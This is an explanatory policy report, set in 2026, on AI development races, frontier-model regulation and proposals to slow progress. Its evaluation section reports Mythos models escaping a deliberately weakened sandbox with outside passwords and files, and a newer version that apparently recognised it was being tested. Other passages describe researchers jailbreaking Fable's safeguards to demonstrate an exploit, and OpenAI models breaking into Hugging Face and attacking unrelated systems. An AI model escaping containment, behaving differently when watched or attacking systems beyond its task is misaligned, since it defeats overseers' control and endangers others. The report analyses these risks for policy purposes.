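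Companies have mostly copied safeguards they could afford. Anthropic introduced its own protections against biological weapons at a reasonable cost, but expects it may not be able to do the same at higher levels of capability. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) covered a critical review of the industry's record. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, objected that the review's approach penalised open models, whose users can add their own controls. A company can also lead its competitors on safety without being very safe. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2026, a C+, but both it and OpenAI got a D+ for existential safety, eWeek reports.

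Anthropic has a further defence, that if careful developers left the race, careless ones would win it. The d/e rule helps to show when this is right. Suppose one team leads another by 0.2 and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety is 0.2. A third team that cares more about safety now joins:

- If it comes in 0.1 behind the leader, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%.
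- If it comes in 0.3 ahead of the old leader, it can afford safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls to 70%.

In this model, a careful company helps if it gets well ahead and uses its lead for safety, but it makes the race more dangerous if it only comes close, even if it means well. The model leaves out the company's example and research, which could help even if it never leads.

A careful company leading the race can also speed it up. *Against racing to AGI* describes one drawback of this. AI systems can help with safety research, but if development goes twice as fast, systems at each level of capability have half as long to help before better ones replace them. Researchers would then know less about safety by the time AI reached any given level. The next generation might be better at safety research, but it would also be more dangerous if something went wrong.

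This criticism grew much stronger on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while it "races to build it first". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) names Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, among at least 80 signatories. The statement attracted both people who want AI to advance faster and those who want it to slow down, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

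The critics pointed to the abandoned promise to pause, and the Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York. In the filing for its share sale, the company had told investors that each version of Claude can help build the next, and had described this as a potential competitive advantage. This is more telling than most of the charges, because Anthropic warns that the same process could escape human control.

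The statement makes a good case that Anthropic is racing, which the company's own staff had said in September, but a weaker case that the world would be safer without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be competing, perhaps with less pressure to publish safety policies. But each would have one fewer close rival, and in all the models above, this usually leaves more room for caution.

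### Are the United States and China in the same race?

Many American leaders cite China as a reason to develop AI quickly. Rendall and colleagues trace how this view took hold. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has since said that whoever wins AI, wins. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written that America needs to speed up its innovation and slow down its geopolitical rivals.

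Chinese companies compete with American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to stay ahead of them, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. But companies can compete to sell AI without their governments racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues' reasons for doubting that China is in such a race are too weak to settle the matter. People who say China is racing also need evidence, and sales of good Chinese models are not enough.

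Believing in a race with China can make American developers less careful even if China is not racing. In the models, a team responds to what it believes about its rival, so developers who wrongly thought China was close behind would take the same safety shortcuts as if it were. China might then see how fast they were moving and start to race. The belief can also make a pause harder to agree on. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if several leading developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. Fortune (2026) said even the American companies were unlikely to agree, with three of them about to sell shares.

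Trump also insists that the United States is ahead. Under the d/e rule, a lead lets a developer be more careful, so a large American lead would be a reason to spend more time on safety. The case for hurrying is stronger if the lead is small, but a small lead also makes the race more dangerous.

A leading American company's safety may be limited more by another American company than by a Chinese one. In the model, each rival limits the leader's safety to d/e, the lead divided by the enmity, and the lowest limit applies. For example, the leader might be 0.05 ahead of another American company, with enmity of 0.5, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese company, with enmity of 1. The American rival would then limit the leader's safety to 0.1, and the Chinese rival would limit it to 0.3. A rule that held both American companies to the same standard could triple the leader's safety without letting the Chinese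 company overtake. If the Chinese company were only 0.05 behind, however, it would limit the leader's safety to 0.05, and a rule for American companies alone could not raise that limit.

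## What does careful, regulated deployment require today?

A common standard for competing developers would have to cover every stage of a model's life, from planning its training to withdrawing it from use. Anthropic's Mythos models are a good example because they went through almost every stage in 2026, including a withdrawal that the American government forced.

### Before outsiders can use the model

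A model can cause harm before its release, so a careful developer starts work before training. The developer predicts what the model will be able to do and prepares the security and safeguards it will need. The developer also writes down why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable and lets outsiders check the argument.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found most of the evidence clearly presented. A second review, in May, was much more critical. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models that had a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By November METR had found a large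 speed-up at Anthropic.

The next requirement is to test the model for dangerous abilities and to test how it behaves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one test of each kind. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that researchers had already published, and the model rediscovered 89.6%. The company also ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that had been deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released five months earlier.

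Some of the large fall from 39% may come from version 5.2 recognising the test, and nobody knows how much. Its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Outside evaluators should test the model too. Britain's AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested version 5.2 before its release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that five large American developers now voluntarily give CAISI early access, and that it has completed more than 40 assessments.

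Developers need to protect the model's weights throughout. Filters, user checks and monitoring work only when the developer runs the model on machines it controls, so a thief with a copy of the weights escapes all of them. Security standards for weights have still not been agreed. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants government agencies to write one and test it in a government facility.

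### One model, two levels of access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected companies and organisations that defend important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar model. The programme later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

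On 9 June the company released a successor in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, was available to anyone. Anthropic explained at the launch that separate AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable. If a request seems to concern hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

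The classifiers are deliberately set to block many harmless requests, so that someone who tricks them a little will probably reach only safe material. But a biologist with a legitimate question also gets a worse answer. Anthropic has since narrowed this safety margin, and Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1 in early testing. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

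Testers tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would get the model to help with a whole class of forbidden requests, and nobody found one in over 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Testing can't show that no such trick exists, and Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

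Careful deployment includes monitoring after release. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days so it can spot attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Some business customers dislike this because they had paid for a service that stored nothing. The company is preparing a version that keeps the data on the customer's own systems and runs automated checks there.

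Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from thinking no existing safeguards were good enough to releasing a Mythos-level model publicly in less than three months. It did this partly by doubling the number of people working on safeguards in the final month. It also chose to release early with overly broad filters instead of waiting for precise ones. That seems reasonable, because the main drawback of an overly broad filter is that it blocks some harmless requests.

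### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

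The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks ordinary programming work more often.

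The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that, as conditions, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious use. The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change.

A government can stop a frontier model within hours of deciding to. It is much less clear whether the government was right to stop Fable 5. Anthropic said the danger was tiny, and although the company had an interest in minimising it, others can easily repeat its comparison with other models. Officials had given Anthropic no written details of their concern when they acted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe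 releases but objects that this action followed no clear or fair process.

Export controls are also a poor tool for safety. They restrict access to a model by nationality, but an American criminal could exploit the same weakness. The order, as Anthropic described it, also did not stop the company's American staff from using the models internally.

In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) connects the episode to the lack of consistent rules. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request but did not want this to become standard practice.

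Forecasters expect more such interventions. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the *initial* public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The June order came just after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because both models had already been released. Some forecasters expected a late date because they thought companies would restrain themselves enough to make government action unnecessary.

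### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Its provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, under Article 93, call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Companies don't need a licence before release, so the Commission will usually be acting on a model that people already use.

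California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which few other laws mention. Under the law, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a release.

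New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will create an office to oversee developers and require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill legislators first approved banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban. Illinois has also passed a transparency bill, SB 315.

Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Donald Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ten days before the Fable directive. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence. An earlier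 draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it.

China's main rules date from August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The regulator can block a service's release, but it focuses much more on the service's output, especially about politics, than on hacking or loss of control. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

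| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August | Yes, through restriction, withdrawal or recall, usually after release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, only reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, only reports and fines |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | No |
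| US export controls | In force | Yes, over foreigners' access, which in June ended everyone's |
| China's 2023 measures | In force | Yes, before public release |

The American rules written for frontier AI don't let anyone stop a release, but the government stopped one overnight using a power written for trade in sensitive goods.

### Models arrive faster than reviews

Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between, so the average gap between releases was about eleven weeks. Ability can change a lot even when the version number changes little. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on a test made up of freelance jobs, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

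| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From one version of Fable to the next, on average | 11 weeks |
| Voluntary federal review | Up to 30 days |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | About 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect | Nearly 2 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general models | Over 5 years |

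A 30-day review fits between two versions, but barely if the evaluators find something that needs repair. A study as thorough as METR's takes as long as developing the next version. Laws take even longer to pass, so legislators cannot sensibly write rules for a particular model or danger. They can give an agency lasting powers and let it update the tests, as the EU has partly done.

Thresholds can also go out of date. SB 53 and the AI Act both identify powerful models mainly by the amount of computation used in training, which works only while computation is a good guide to ability.

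### METR's finding at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

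METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's faster progress. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, with a very uncertain central estimate of 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share applies to the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. People still direct the research. METR learned that AI mostly assists them, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

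Staff perceived a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight because people answered with little thought, and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The main estimate is also open to doubt. Its index consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

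Independent measurements are mixed on whether AI progress is accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Yet the Institute for Progress noted that Epoch's data showed no recent speed-up as of August. The difference may be partly because METR could see models nobody outside had used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anyone who tests only public models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

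METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. If the estimate of a doubled pace is right, a 30-day review now spans as much progress as a 60-day review used to. AI abilities could also improve faster without a matching rise in computation, which would make computation a less reliable threshold for laws that use it.

Another of METR's findings should worry regulators who rely on companies' own reports. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. This may not have been deliberate, since the pace was changing quickly. But a state that received only the public report would have underestimated the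 acceleration.

### How much can an embedded evaluator see?

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. They have almost as much access as an employee, so they can examine unreleased models, question researchers and notice what a formal report omits. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators as part of its commitment to pacing, and OpenAI later did the same.

thezvi welcomes the commitment but reports that neither company has given evaluators fully employee-like access, mainly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. That concern is legitimate, since someone who knows how one company trains its models could help a rival a great deal, even by accident.

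METR's study, a separate project that began earlier, gives the best available idea of what deep access involves. The researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computation and efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts. They interviewed about 15 key staff members, though some sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic refused to provide information in a few cases. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers what kind of access it had and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

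Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the danger METR was studying. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

The argument justifies keeping the details from the public and from competitors, but not from a government body that can hold secrets. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for companies' transparency reports, in which developers would file a complete copy with a regulator and an independent party would settle disputes over what to remove. An embedded evaluator could report to the same regulator. At present, evaluators have no power to delay a model and depend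 on the company's goodwill for access.

### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported them earlier because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have required useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Amodei thought Mythos Preview had made the hacking danger clear, and that biological dangers might soon follow.

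The essay bases its proposal on aviation. Just as an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers, an AI model above a certain computation threshold would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

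The comparison with aviation has a weakness, which Amodei partly acknowledges. Aviation inspectors can learn from decades of crashes and know how to test a wing, but there is no accepted test for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, as Khan points out. An inspector could measure how often a model escapes a sandbox, but nobody could say what rate is safe, particularly if the model detects that it is being tested. Amodei also thinks later systems may be more like nuclear material than aircraft and need stricter control.

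OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The plan would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI also wanted the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could replace the state laws quickly, while the tests and trained assessors might take years, leaving nothing effective in force in the meantime. By November Amodei was arguing that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further.

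### Would strict rules protect the biggest companies?

Regulation often favors companies that can already afford to comply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Khan describes mandatory audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. OpenAI's plan has the further problem that CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it tests.

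A high threshold for required testing would exempt small companies, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to have it tested. The government could also pay for the tests. It is harder to prevent AI companies from shaping the testing methods in their own favor, because they employ most of the experts. Publishing the methods for comment would at least let outsiders object.

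A government can also abuse the power to block. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, warned that officials could use early access to models against companies they dislike. Recent events give this fear some basis. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials distrusted his links to Anthropic. The power would be harder to misuse if it were limited to a few named risks and required written reasons and a right of appeal. The June directive offered little such protection.

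### Could a government do the work?

CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and the Institute for Progress thinks it needs at least $84 million a year. Without enough staff, CAISI might approve models it had barely examined or hold up safe ones for months. If developers may release a model whenever the agency misses its deadline, as in OpenAI's plan, they benefit from a weak agency. But if they must wait until the agency finishes, a government could block any company by working slowly.

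The task is smaller than it sounds, however, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose five companies each produce a major model every eleven weeks, or about 24 models a year in total. If each review took 30 days, the agency would have about two under way at a time. Even if it studied every model for eleven weeks, it would need only five teams working continuously. The agency would have difficulty finding enough qualified people, since the companies can pay them far more, but $84 million is small compared with the cost of the industry the agency would oversee.

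Tests for loss of control do not yet exist, and better funding alone would not produce them. In the meantime, an agency could check things that are easier to establish, such as whether a developer secures its model weights, investigates incidents and implements the safeguards it has promised.

### Models that never reach the public

Most of these rules take effect when a company offers a model to somebody else. The federal review comes before release to other trusted partners, and China's assessment comes before a public launch. Before then, a company can use a model internally for months, with large amounts of computing power, to help build its successor. The three unreleased models that METR identified at Anthropic were in this position.

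Strict rules that cover only release could make the problem worse. If release becomes slower and more expensive while internal use stays unregulated, companies have a reason to keep their best models to themselves for longer. The public would be further behind, and fewer outsiders could notice a fault. The Institute for Progress adds that a large gap between internal and public models could give one company dangerous economic or political power.

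In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Outsiders can't check how many employees hold this view or what they have seen. But the break-in at Hugging Face showed that keeping a dangerous model internal isn't safe either.

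Regulators could instead require an assessment before a model begins important work inside the company, such as writing the code for its successor. SB 53 takes a small step towards this with its summaries of internal risk. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require developers to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and to protect employees who report problems. The main objection to requiring assessments before internal use is that this would regulate a company's daily work, where the start of "use" is hard to define and easy to hide. An evaluator embedded in the company could track this far better than an inspector who arrives shortly before a launch.

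## Can development be slowed enough for safeguards to keep up?

New AI models arrive much faster than governments can write rules for them. Slower development would give safeguards a chance to catch up. Whether they would depends on how long a slowdown could last and how much safety researchers could learn in that time.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for tools to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown. They thought companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi admired the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than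 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slowing AI development for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had acted together like fanatics, attacking systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

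Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 would have achieved little at the time. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so using them to study the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, companies would also use the time for testing, running their operations more carefully, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

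Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would let evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits with their governments' help, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Keeping new abilities from the public would not reduce the danger from models inside the companies, and might increase it.

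### What exactly would a company have to do?

A week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published four ways for the American government to slow the country's AI companies. *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with the simplest and moving to better but harder ones, using only one of the middle two.

| Rule | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
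|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: all computing power serves customers | 100% for customers | Simple, and quick to introduce | Leaves no computing power for safety research |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Treats every company alike | Gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Slows development most when AI is speeding it up most | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
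| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Rewards anything that reduces risk, not just slowness | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

The rule on shares requires companies to publish their safety research because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable, and much work does both. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its products would pay for all of the research and then have to give the results to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published work, which would make it less relevant to the models that matter most.

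A limit of 1% a month is much looser than American aviation rules, which allow only a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour that an aircraft suffers a catastrophic failure. The AI Futures Project defends its figure as an improvement on development at full speed. In its example, a well-run limit reduces the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with milder measures. Companies would have to assess risks before training a powerful model or using it internally, pass independent tests, admit embedded evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

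This is a shorter version of the nine-month rule. If new models kept arriving every eleven weeks, a 90-day wait would prevent each one from helping to build its immediate successor, while a 60-day wait would leave it 17 days to help. In both cases the company could keep using the previous model, so research would slow only by the difference between what the old and new models can contribute. That difference may be small in an ordinary year and very large if AI is rapidly improving itself.

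The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke it. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

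The Sanders-Casar bill's definition of superintelligence needs work. The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or can destroy or disempower humanity. The definition in MeriTalk's summary, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), is broader. It includes AI that merely matches people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and AI that someone could easily modify to do so, which might cover some models already on sale. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when the banned system would already exist, so the ban would rely heavily on the bill's other rules, which apply earlier.

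### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of Amodei's proposal. A new model that advances the frontier may not help with research on future models for 14 days, though it may do safety work. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic has also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

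Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the extra time had let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Still, the company found useful work to do with the time, and the main doubt about a pause in 2023 was whether developers would find any.

The 14-day rule is unlikely to slow research much. Two weeks is less than a fifth of the average gap between versions of Fable, and older models remain available throughout. The rule also gives staff a chance to notice a serious fault before a new model starts to influence its successor. Researchers can use the six-week delay to find better training methods, and if they do, the January model may be more capable than the November one would have been.

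Not all competitors have joined in. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### How much safety work would be enough?

Judging whether six weeks or two years is enough requires some idea of how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model to address this question. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed.

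A regulator promises that the hazard rate for a permanent loss of control will never exceed a ceiling, c. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake. Development can therefore last at most 30 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard of every later model. If running a model would have a hazard of h without any protection, its actual hazard is h × e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard, because e^(−0.69) is about a half. For the final model to stay under the ceiling,

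h × e^(−S) ≤ c, so S ≥ ln(h/c)

In Gan's example, h is 2.82 a month, so the final model with no protection would cause a catastrophe in about eleven days on average. The ceiling c for the whole industry is 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance each month. Since h is about 57 times c, S must be at least the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is about 4.05, or 5.84 halvings.

In the example, a company usually devotes 5% of its computing power to safety and needs eight months for each halving. If it devotes all its computing power to safety, it has 20 times as much for the work but learns only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. Each halving then takes 2.94 months, so 5.84 halvings take 17.2 months.

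That fits within 30 months, but it leaves out the computing power needed to develop the models. It also assumes that safety research is as productive as in the example. If the research were less than 57% as productive (17.2 ÷ 30), even 30 months spent entirely on safety work would not be enough, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

Gan then looks for a policy that works in practice. For the first year, the company does only safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. It can then repeat the original 18-month schedule using 12.5% of its computing power for development instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research. This keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

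| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety work only, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 8% at 69% productivity, 2% at 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work only, then 40% of computing power on safety | 100% | 8% at 100% productivity | 4.1% |
| 12 months of safety work only, then the usual 5% on safety | 108% | 9% at 100% productivity, where it breaks the ceiling | 4.7% |

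At full speed, the risk is 75% if safety research is as productive as assumed. The first policy reduces it to 8% even if research is less productive. Its 13% loss over five years looks modest because AI services become much more valuable towards the end. But customers would get nothing at all for the first 30 months, and no company could easily survive that without help. Better evidence about research productivity would allow a much smaller loss. If a regulator could rule out productivity below 100% of the assumed level, it could choose the second policy, which reduces the loss by more than two-thirds.

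### The numbers are judgements

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. They include the 18 months, the 75% risk, the fall to 40% and the year a rival would need to catch up.

The productivity of safety research is the most important input and also the least well supported. Gan infers it by treating the fall from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause, and calculates that each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured such a figure, and if the 40% guess is wrong, the 8.3% estimate is wrong too.

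Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous would expect safety work to need less time to reduce the hazard to the same ceiling. If the risk at full speed is 10% instead of 75%, and the ceiling and everything else stay the same, the final model's unprotected hazard is about 4.4 times the ceiling. All-out safety work could reduce it to the ceiling in a little over six months. Gan instead lowers the ceiling in line with the risk, which leaves the required time unchanged.

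The policy also depends on knowledge from early models helping to protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models grew stronger, spending a year on learning first would keep both promises only if safety research were more productive than the example assumes. Researchers have some reason to worry about this, because methods that reveal a weak model's intentions might fail on a model that can hide them.

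The formula S ≥ ln(h/c) does not depend on any of these guesses. A government that sets a limit on risk also sets a minimum amount of safety knowledge, and it needs some evidence that researchers can produce that much in time.

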